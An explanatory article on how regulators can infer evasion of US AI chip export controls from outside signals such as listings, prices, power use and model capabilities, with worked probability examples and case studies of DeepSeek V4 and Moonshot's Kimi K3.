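# Detecting Evasion of AI Chip Rules from Outside Signals

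## What are chip rules, and why look for evasion from outside?

A chip rule is a legal or technical limit on who may hold an advanced AI chip, where the chip may be, or what it may do. The best-known chip rules are the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 to keep such chips out of China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that smuggled chips still made up roughly a third of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025, with a wide margin of error. Because chips sold abroad send no reports to the US government, regulators have to infer most evasion, meaning the breaking of a chip rule, from outside signals.

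### Accelerators and how to count them

The chips at issue are accelerators, which are built for the calculations that AI needs. Training a large model means multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many of these multiplications at once. Most of the accelerators that smugglers want are data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, named for an earlier use) designed by the US company Nvidia.

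In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, explains why it restricts advanced chips. Anyone with enough computing power can train and run AI models that help develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and that support cyber-espionage and disinformation. The controls also depend on Chinese developers having no good substitute for the restricted chips. That was largely true when the controls began. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Chinese developers had trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers have since taken over much of their home market, so it is less true now.

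Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI bases the conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second, which are calculations on short numbers, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros. On this measure, 60 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal 19 H100e, and a batch of about 80,000 chips, half of them newer B200s, equals about 141,000 H100e. The measure doesn't include memory. An H200 counts as one H100e because it calculates as fast as an H100, although its larger and faster memory makes it better for much AI work.

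US regulations use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

### Rules on the seller and rules inside the chip

Export controls apply to people and companies. Anyone who sells a chip or later passes it on needs a license before it goes to certain countries or customers, and can be prosecuted for sending it without one. The controls don't change the chip itself, so an H100 runs as well in Shenzhen as in Texas.

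The other family of rules would put the limit in the hardware or its built-in software. Under local enforcement, a chip applies a limit itself, without reporting to anyone. For example, it might stop working when a license key expires, or block connections to a cluster above a set size. Export controls are already law, but no US rule requires local enforcement on accelerators today, so it is still a proposal.

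Device telemetry, the reports that a chip or server sends about its location, condition or use, is separate from both. It does not prevent any activity, but it would replace much guesswork. CNAS recommends location software that a chip's owner could use to prove the chip is not in China. If BIS made such proof a condition of importing chips, it would learn roughly how many had been diverted, which ones, and which exporters and middlemen had handled them.

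### From October 2022 to the H200

Before 2022, the US government had restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, including Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began restricting chips by performance, requiring a license to export any chip above certain limits to China. Such limits give chipmakers a reason to design chips that fall just below them. In October 2023 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the parameters, extended the controls to more countries, and began requiring notice of exports of some chips just below the threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes.

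Nvidia then developed the H20, a chip that complied with the new limits. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count, before the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the chip in April 2025. The department lifted the restriction in July, and China's government responded by restricting H20 imports.

Much the same thing happened with the more powerful H200, on a larger scale. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In a rule that followed on January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would deny applications to sell these customers chips below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and said it would review them case by case. The chips have to pass through the United States for laboratory testing,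 where they incur a 25 percent tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

Although the US had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China admitted its first H200s in August under its own import licenses. Each buyer had a US allowance of up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

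AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the situation in November. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet firms had received about 10,000 chips each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

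The US thus restricts the export of these chips to China, and China restricts their import. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those 600,000 chips lack only Beijing's permission. Someone who smuggles an H200 past Chinese customs may be breaking only Chinese law, so finding H200s in a Shanghai data center is no longer enough to show that anyone evaded a US rule.

### The rules in December 2026

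The newest US controls took effect on November 19, 2026. They formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

Under the new rule, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be transit points for smuggled goods. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt on condition of monthly reports. These reports are no more reliable than the companies that file them.

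The other part changes the law on renting. A Chinese company can train a model by renting time on accelerators in a foreign data center and using them over the internet. For years this was generally legal. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In April 2026, Epoch AI still described overseas rental by Chinese customers as generally permitted, subject to sanctions lists and some restrictions on end use.

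That description now holds only for small rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The threshold is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards, and BIS adds together data centers that operate as a linked whole. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

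Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. So a Chinese developer that has been training on thousands of rented chips in Malaysia since the summer is not clearly evading the rules yet. The legal status of older rentals is less settled than the 2009 opinion might suggest, because in the new rule BIS makes claims about them that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

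None of this requires chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, might add that requirement, but as of early December 2026 it is not law. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and negotiators are considering including the bill in the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of chip bills for that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

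Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not lead to telemetry. The committee's version, as quoted by the blogger Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could satisfy that wording with signals that locate the chip, but also with periodic on-site audits or statements from the companies concerned. Rehman objects that inspections on a predictable schedule give smugglers time to prepare, which seems right.

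Industry has questioned whether the location signals would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia, one of its members, may have said otherwise in private. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says company representatives told him they could do the tracking, though never in writing.

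### Three kinds of evasion

Diversion means redirecting legally sold chips to a forbidden buyer or country. It accounts for nearly all the evasion that investigators have documented so far. Typically, a company in a permitted country orders servers, names itself as the final user, and sends them on. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarizes one prosecution in which the buyer was supposedly a Florida real-estate firm, which prosecutors say had never completed a property deal.

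A second way to evade a chip rule is to alter a chip's hardware or software to remove a limit that its maker locked in. The chip need not move, and its owner may have bought it lawfully. No US rule yet requires accelerators to carry such locks, so this kind of evasion is mostly a future problem, and evidence about how it might look has to come from other locked products.

The third kind is forbidden use of a permitted chip. The chip is unmodified, in its permitted location and held by its licensed owner, but it is running work that the rules prohibit. The November rule has made this category much bigger. It would now include a data center in Thailand that holds its chips legally but quietly rents 5,000 of them to a Chinese developer without a license. The rental would involve no shipment for customs officers to inspect.

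### What a regulator has without telemetry

Without telemetry, BIS relies on documents and inspections, and both can fail. In the case of the server maker Super Micro, US prosecutors allege that the company's auditors counted dummy machines after the real ones had left for China. The prosecutors also describe a recording in which a broker and others use a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers just before a Commerce Department inspection.

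BIS also has a small budget for the job. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases had probably made about $140 million in profit, more than twice BIS's annual export enforcement budget of $55 million. And BIS has no power to search a warehouse in China, where selling export-controlled chips is not a crime.

That legality also means that part of the trade happens in the open, where outsiders can watch it. An outside signal is evidence of evasion gathered without data from the chips themselves. A regulator without telemetry needs such signals to judge how much evasion is happening and to decide where to send its few investigators. An AI model that seems too good for its developer's known hardware may point to undisclosed chips. The electricity that a data center draws limits how many accelerators can be running inside it. Prices on the gray market, the trade in restricted chips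 outside the maker's authorized channels, give some idea of how hard the chips are to get. If locked chips come into use, a premium for unlocked or modified ones would suggest that somebody has learned to remove the lock and that customers want the result. Sale listings and tender documents show dealers offering restricted chips, and sometimes institutions asking for them by name.

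## How much can one outside signal prove?

A regulator may want an outside signal to show that evasion exists, who did it, how much there is, or whether it is rising or falling. Most signals are good for one or two of these purposes and poor for the rest.

Shop listings are useful for detecting evasion. Epoch AI recounts that in August 2024 The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips, and a Times reporter spoke to 11 of them. That leaves little doubt that somebody was getting chips past the controls. But one vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips and another described a single order of 2,000, so the number of stores is a poor guide to the number of chips.

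A signal can identify who holds banned chips without making it any clearer how many there are in total. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports banned chips at one company. Nvidia replied that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket", which could be true even if the report is correct.

Global accounting, by contrast, can roughly limit how large a hidden cluster could be, but it can't identify who has one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million as the rough upper limit. Many of the untraced chips may belong to small, law-abiding owners. Satellite images have a similar weakness. Epoch AI uses them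 to estimate the capacity of data centers, but in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* it concedes that even a perfect analysis may not show who uses the building. Under the November rule on rentals, compliance can depend entirely on who that is.

Prices are most useful for spotting changes in supply. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. This suggests that fewer chips were getting through, but the price rise doesn't show whether supply fell from 10,000 chips a month to 5,000 or from 1,000 to 500.

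### From a signal to a probability

Suppose a regulator has a list of 1,000 data centers, and 10% of them hold forbidden chips. This 10% is the base rate, the share of all cases that involve evasion, whether or not a signal appears. Suppose also that a signal appears at 80% of the sites with forbidden chips and at 20% of the rest.

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden chips | 80 | 20 | 100 |
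| No forbidden chips | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The 180 innocent sites that show the signal are false positives, and the 20 guilty sites that don't show it are false negatives. Of the 260 sites with the signal, 80 hold forbidden chips, or about 31%. The signal appears at four-fifths of the guilty sites, but most sites that show it are innocent because innocent sites are so much more common.

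The likelihood ratio is a quicker way to do the same calculation. It is the probability of the signal if evasion occurred divided by the probability of the signal if it did not, here 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Multiplying the odds of evasion before the signal by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 out of 13, or about 31% as before.

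The probability that a site holds forbidden chips also depends on the base rate. If 1% of the sites held forbidden chips, the same signal would raise the probability to 4%. Regulators rarely know the base rate, and it changes with the list of sites they start from. It might be fairly high among new cloud companies that have bought thousands of servers through a middleman. It is tiny among buildings in general. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that about 943,000 US commercial buildings draw more than 25 kilowatts on average, roughly what a hidden site with 16 H100s would need.

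A probability of 31% is not enough to convict anyone, but it is very useful for deciding where to look. Inspectors who visited the 260 sites with the signal would find 80 of the 100 offenders with about a quarter of the work of visiting every site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to more intrusive checks. These steps are meant for a treaty whose members have agreed to inspections, so a US agency with doubts about a data center in Shenzhen can't get far through them.

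### Independent signals and repeated ones

Suppose a second signal is as strong as the first and independent of it, meaning that among guilty sites, and separately among innocent ones, those with the first signal are as likely as the others to show the second. The second signal then appears at 64 of the 80 guilty sites that showed the first, and at 36 of the 180 innocent ones. Of the 100 sites with both signals, 64 hold forbidden chips, so the probability has risen to 64%.

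But a regulator who waits for both signals will miss 36 of the 100 offenders, up from 20 with one signal.

If the second report only repeats the first, it appears at the same 260 sites and the probability stays at 31%. Many real cases fall between repetition and full independence. A second newspaper might interview the same dealer but also obtain a photograph of the servers. If, among those 260 sites, its story were twice as likely to appear where the chips were present as where they were absent, the probability would rise to 47%.

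Reports about chips often repeat each other because few people have direct knowledge and everyone else quotes them. For example, in January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said his understanding was that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had "about 50,000 H100s" (Fortune, 2025). Days later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis published a more careful version in *DeepSeek Debates*. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, but warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". They thought only about 10,000 were H100s, since the Hopper generation also includes the export-compliant H20 and H800.

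In April the House Select Committee on China alleged that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors. The lawmakers took this figure from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal (2025). The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), gives the number with the word "reportedly" and does not mention SemiAnalysis. Probably 10,000 of the processors are A100s that DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, bought in 2021, before any restrictions.

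An executive, a firm of analysts, a congressional committee and several newspapers all described these chips, but they may have been repeating a single estimate rather than confirming it independently. Wang could have had separate information, but the matching number makes repetition a real possibility.

Sometimes outsiders can't check whether a claim depends on the same sources as the evidence they already have. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior US official says that DeepSeek trained a model on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips but would not explain how the government knew. The claim might rest on secret intelligence, which would make it valuable new evidence, or on the same market gossip that analysts hear.

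Formal estimates can share sources too. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its estimate of total smuggling on an earlier one from CNAS, and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. The three estimates roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be.

Physical signals can be dependent even when no source has copied another. An ordinary data center full of legal servers draws heavy, steady power and has a large cooling plant. Once a regulator has seen the data center's electricity records, a satellite picture of its chillers adds very little to the case that its chips are forbidden.

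### Chips in place and chips arriving

The stock of smuggled chips is the number in place at a given moment, and the flow is the number that arrive over a period. The two can move in opposite directions. If smugglers bring in 300,000 chips one year and 100,000 the next, the flow has dropped by two-thirds, but the stock has grown unless more chips wore out that year than arrived. An official could therefore truthfully say that smuggling had fallen sharply while Chinese developers had more smuggled computing power than ever.

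Some signals track the stock of chips, while others track the flow. A data center's power draw depends on the stock of chips running there. Gray-market prices respond more to the flow, since buyers bid for whatever is on offer that month. Listings are harder to interpret. According to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), thousands of B300s, chips from the Blackwell generation, went up for sale after the US restricted remote access in November. If the sellers were getting rid of chips they already owned, the extra listings don't show that more chips had been smuggled. They could still lead to more smuggling later if the chips were outside China and the buyers are inside it.

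Comparing the number of chips a company has imported with the number it now holds can reveal a problem. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The other 50,000 or so could be missing from the inventory because they were in transit, in storage or sold to someone else, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have gone to China. A US indictment has since accused a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, as AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports. If prosecutors can prove that allegation, it will show who diverted servers and where they went, which the comparison could not.

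### Why known cases are a poor sample

The cases that journalists and prosecutors have found may not be representative of all evasion, because some schemes are much easier to find than others. Dealers need customers, so they have to advertise, or at least answer when a stranger asks for chips, which a company that smuggles chips for its own use can avoid. All the diversion cases that Epoch AI knew of in April 2026 went through middlemen. This may mean that most smugglers use them, or that investigators mainly catch the ones who do.

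Large orders also attract more scrutiny. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, which it would be unlikely to do for an order of two servers. Catching a repeat offender can also expose years of earlier deals, but a one-time smuggler who escapes detection has no later deals that could lead investigators back to the first.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard the authorities look. In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that the US was stepping up its work against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). If investigators uncover 10% of 200 schemes in one year and 20% of 150 schemes in the next, known cases rise from 20 to 30 even though evasion has fallen by a quarter. Inferring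 a trend from cases therefore requires knowing the detection rate, the share of all evasion that is discovered, which nobody observes directly.

### Testing a signal

Four questions help in judging any outside signal: what besides evasion can produce it, how large the evasion must be before the signal appears, how long after the evasion it appears, and how easily someone can fake or suppress it.

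The denominator of the likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears without evasion, which depends on innocent causes. A surprisingly good AI model might come from smuggled chips, but it might also come from better algorithms or from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Ideally a regulator would measure this rate in places where there is no evasion. In practice, investigators spend their time on suspicious places, so this is often the number they know least about.

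Small violations are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders can usually find a data center of 10,000 H100e if nobody has tried to hide it, whereas 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container. But a rental to Chinese customers can break the November rule at about 760 H100s. A signal may therefore work well for the largest projects and still miss much illegal activity.

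Timing matters because Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable warning signs", before the evader gains a meaningful advantage. By that standard, a strong new model is a late signal, since its developer has already finished training it. Court documents can come even later. BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to one suspicious buyer long before an indictment made the allegations public. Late evidence can't stop the training run, but it can still help to convict a smuggler or estimate the stock of chips.

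Evaders also respond to being watched. Wasil and colleagues describe a way around each detection method: a developer might put a data center inside a power plant to mask its electricity use, pump its heat into a large body of water, or buy through shell companies. The US official in the Reuters story expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that could reveal its American chips. Signals can also falsely suggest that someone has chips, as when a dealer advertises servers he doesn't have.

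Both tactics lower the likelihood ratio. In the 1,000-site example, suppose half of the evaders who would have shown the signal learn to suppress it. The signal then appears at 40% of guilty sites instead of 80%, and the probability that a site showing it is guilty falls from 31% to 18%. If suppression leaves the signal at only 20% of guilty sites, it is as common there as at innocent sites, and seeing it no longer changes the regulator's estimate.

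## What does an unexpectedly strong AI model reveal about its chips?

When a Chinese developer releases a model that comes close to the best American ones, people often suspect smuggled chips. They reason that training such a good model takes more computation than the developer had legal access to, so somebody broke a chip rule.

Outsiders can often estimate the computation fairly well, because some Chinese developers publish the necessary numbers. Outsiders usually know much less about how many legal chips a developer could use. Even a real shortage of legal chips doesn't prove evasion, since a developer may make up for it with better methods or by training its model on a stronger model's answers. In 2026 US officials accused two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of using forbidden chips. Both accusations seem to have been based on something other than how good the models were.

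### Estimating the computation

Analysts usually start from this approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model processes, each typically a short word or part of a longer one. For each token in training, the chips multiply every parameter by some value and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations. They then work backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

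Only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process a given token, should go into the formula. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Putting 671 billion into the formula would overestimate the computation by a factor of about 18.

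The formula leaves out the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention is a small part of the total for short texts, but its share grows with their length. The formula also covers only the main training run, so it excludes failed runs, experiments and most of the reinforcement learning that now follows. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and training reinforces the good ones. Writing the answers also takes a lot of computation.

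To estimate the number of chips from the number of operations, an analyst also has to know how fast the chips actually ran. Chips never reach their advertised speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

### DeepSeek V3 in 2024

DeepSeek's V3 is now an old model, but it is still a good worked example because the company disclosed both sides of the calculation. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it gave the number of training tokens as 14.8 trillion. The formula then gives:

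6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the October 2022 US limits, and could sell it to Chinese customers until the US tightened those limits a year later. The chip calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The main run took 2.66 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Two shorter stages brought the total to about 2.8 million.

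Dividing the operations by the hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, a believable 17% or so of the H800's top speed for 8-bit numbers. If DeepSeek had reported fewer than about 460,000 hours, outsiders would have known that something was wrong, because 2,048 H800s would have needed that many even running at full speed without a pause. But the check is imprecise. An analyst who knew only the number of operations and the length of the run would have estimated 3,500 chips if they guessed that the chips reached 10% of their top speed, or 1,200 if they guessed 30%.

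At a rental price of $2 an hour, the training cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek pointed out that this figure excludes its earlier research and experiments, which must have used many more chip-hours. But a company that had only bought chips legally could easily have done the final run.

V3 couldn't settle the argument about DeepSeek's hardware. SemiAnalysis believed that the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, but the V3 run would have occupied only 2,048 of them, or 4%, so a company with far fewer chips could also have trained the model.

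The number of chips needed to train a model of V3's size has since fallen. A.X K2, a model built for a South Korean government project, is about that size, with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers planned its training around 512 of Nvidia's B200s running for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 1,200 H100e and would fit in 64 ordinary eight-chip servers. A Chinese developer could rent that many abroad or buy them from a smuggler, and nobody could tell which from the finished model.

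### DeepSeek V4

The most specific accusation against DeepSeek came before the model's release. On February 23, 2026, a US official told Reuters that the company had used banned Blackwell chips. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, a region in northern China, but wouldn't explain how DeepSeek had obtained them. The news site The Information had already reported that DeepSeek was smuggling chips to train its next model.

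Outsiders first tested the model, V4, in April, so the official can't have used its public performance to work out which chips DeepSeek had. The claim must have had some other basis, which the official kept secret.

The published details of V4 don't settle the matter either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large version with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. By the formula, training it took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as V3. If DeepSeek had used H800s again, as efficiently as before, the run would have taken about 160 days on 2,048 chips or 65 days on 5,000. The main run therefore didn't require Blackwells, though they would have made it faster.

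The later stages of training are harder to estimate because the formula doesn't cover them. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then merged the abilities of more than ten of them into the final model. This work may have taken a large share of V4's chip-hours, while the equivalent work for V3 took 0.2%.

An estimate like this also depends on the developer's honesty. Anyone can download V4 and count its parameters, but the files don't show how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on. If DeepSeek's figure is true, an analyst who assumed the same amount of text as for V3 would have underestimated the computation by more than half.

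In 2024, DeepSeek named the H800 as the chip it used to train V3 and said how many it used, but it doesn't name the chips in its descriptions of V4's training systems and main training run. It reports testing one piece of software that coordinates work between chips on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which suggests that it was preparing V4 for Chinese chips. However, the speed gains it reports are for running models, including during reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show which chips did the main training.

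A company would keep quiet about smuggled chips, but it could also have innocent reasons for silence. DeepSeek may not have wanted to draw US attention to a legal supplier, or to publicize that it still relied on American chips when Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese ones.

V4's number format is poor evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells. DeepSeek stores much of the model as 4-bit numbers, which Blackwells can calculate with directly and Hopper chips can't. But DeepSeek says that in training it converted these numbers back to 8 bits before calculating, which Hopper chips can do. Shorter numbers also save memory on any chip, so DeepSeek had a reason to use them even without Blackwells.

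It is also debatable how surprising V4 was. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind in reasoning. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two whose questions are not public.

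| Test | DeepSeek V4 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 78% |

V4 seems to have nearly caught up on the mathematics, but it is far behind on the last two tests, the non-public ones. CAISI combined the results using a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. By this estimate, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were more than ten times V4's.

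An eight-month lag makes DeepSeek's performance weaker evidence of smuggled chips. A developer that far behind can learn from months of published research and will often need less computation than the leaders did. But the lag doesn't rule out smuggling, because DeepSeek may have had Blackwells and used them badly, or had too few to make much difference.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, gave Washington a bigger surprise in mid-July 2026 when it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion total parameters. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and beat the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 on a similar test.

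On July 22, about a week after the release, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot on X of breaking US export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios alleged the company had acquired servers containing GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had also "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". Acquiring the servers would be hard to do legally. Kratsios also treated the use of chips in Thailand as a violation, but it might have been an ordinary rental, which was generally legal until November.

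Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, that is, training K3 on the American model's outputs. The company had allegedly built an internal platform to do this on a large scale and kept changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). AI researchers disagreed about whether Fable had come out early enough to be used in training K3. Others thought K3's own technical innovations deserved more credit (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

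Moonshot and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment at the time. The next day, Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* that the US government was investigating both the chips and the distillation. The Commerce Department's part was a formal inquiry into whether Chinese firms were getting access to advanced US chips. The inquiry had apparently produced no public finding about K3 by early December.

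The most detailed public account of K3's training came from The Information, whose anonymous sources said Moonshot had used Blackwells belonging to two Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, neither company had enough chips, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across several data centers. This supports the general accusation, but it may not confirm what Kratsios said. GB300s usually come in racks of 72 chips, and the White House said some of them were in Thailand, so the two accounts probably describe different machines.

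More evidence about Moonshot appeared in November, when Bloomberg obtained financing documents for 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. The documents named Moonshot as the customer. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputed the documents and denied doing business with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked about the deal, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records.

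If the documents are accurate, Moonshot was renting Blackwells inside China, and the chips got there illegally unless somebody had an export license for them. But the deal dates from August, after K3's release, so these servers can't have trained K3. They would also be too few to matter much for a model of that size. At eight chips per server, they would hold 256 chips, half as many as the Korean project planned to use for a model with a quarter of K3's parameters.

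Whether the model itself prompted the suspicion is less clear here than with DeepSeek. K3's success clearly made Washington pay attention, but Kratsios could not have learned from test scores that the servers contained GB300s or that some were in Thailand. Unless those details were guesses, they came from another source, and US officials had already spent months examining whether Chinese firms were getting chips through foreign subsidiaries. The release probably affected when Kratsios made the accusation and how many people noticed it, rather than what it contained.

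### Other ways to get a strong model

A developer may have bought enough chips before the rules forbade it. V4's main run would have taken about 3,300 H100e for 100 days at V3's efficiency. The 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's parent company probably bought in 2021 are equivalent to almost exactly that many H100s. They would have performed worse in practice, because A100s lack the 8-bit format that made V3's training efficient, and by 2026 many were probably worn out or in use for other work. But the example shows how hard it is to rule out that a developer had enough legal capacity.

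Permitted chips are another possible explanation, but a limited one. An H20 calculates at only about 15% of an H100's speed, so the V4 run would have needed about 22,000 of them. That is a small part of what Chinese buyers legally imported, but companies generally prefer to use H20s to run models. Moonshot reportedly runs K3 on H20s, and it ran short of computing power soon after the release. H200s are much better for training, but China first let them in in August 2026, so H200s inside China can't explain V4 or K3.

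The model might have been trained partly on Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that a researcher at a large Chinese technology company thought that training a leading model on these chips was difficult or impossible, and that buyers had to wait months for delivery. This is only one anonymous opinion, and a Chinese developer might be able to use Huawei chips for some stages of training even if it needed Nvidia chips for others.

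I take overseas rental most seriously as an explanation for K3. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot had arranged to use Blackwells through a data center in Indonesia, but dropped the plan in November when the US announced its new rule on remote access. So the company was willing to spend heavily on foreign computing power while the law allowed it. A model's strength doesn't show whether it was trained on Blackwells rented in Indonesia or smuggled into Qingyang.

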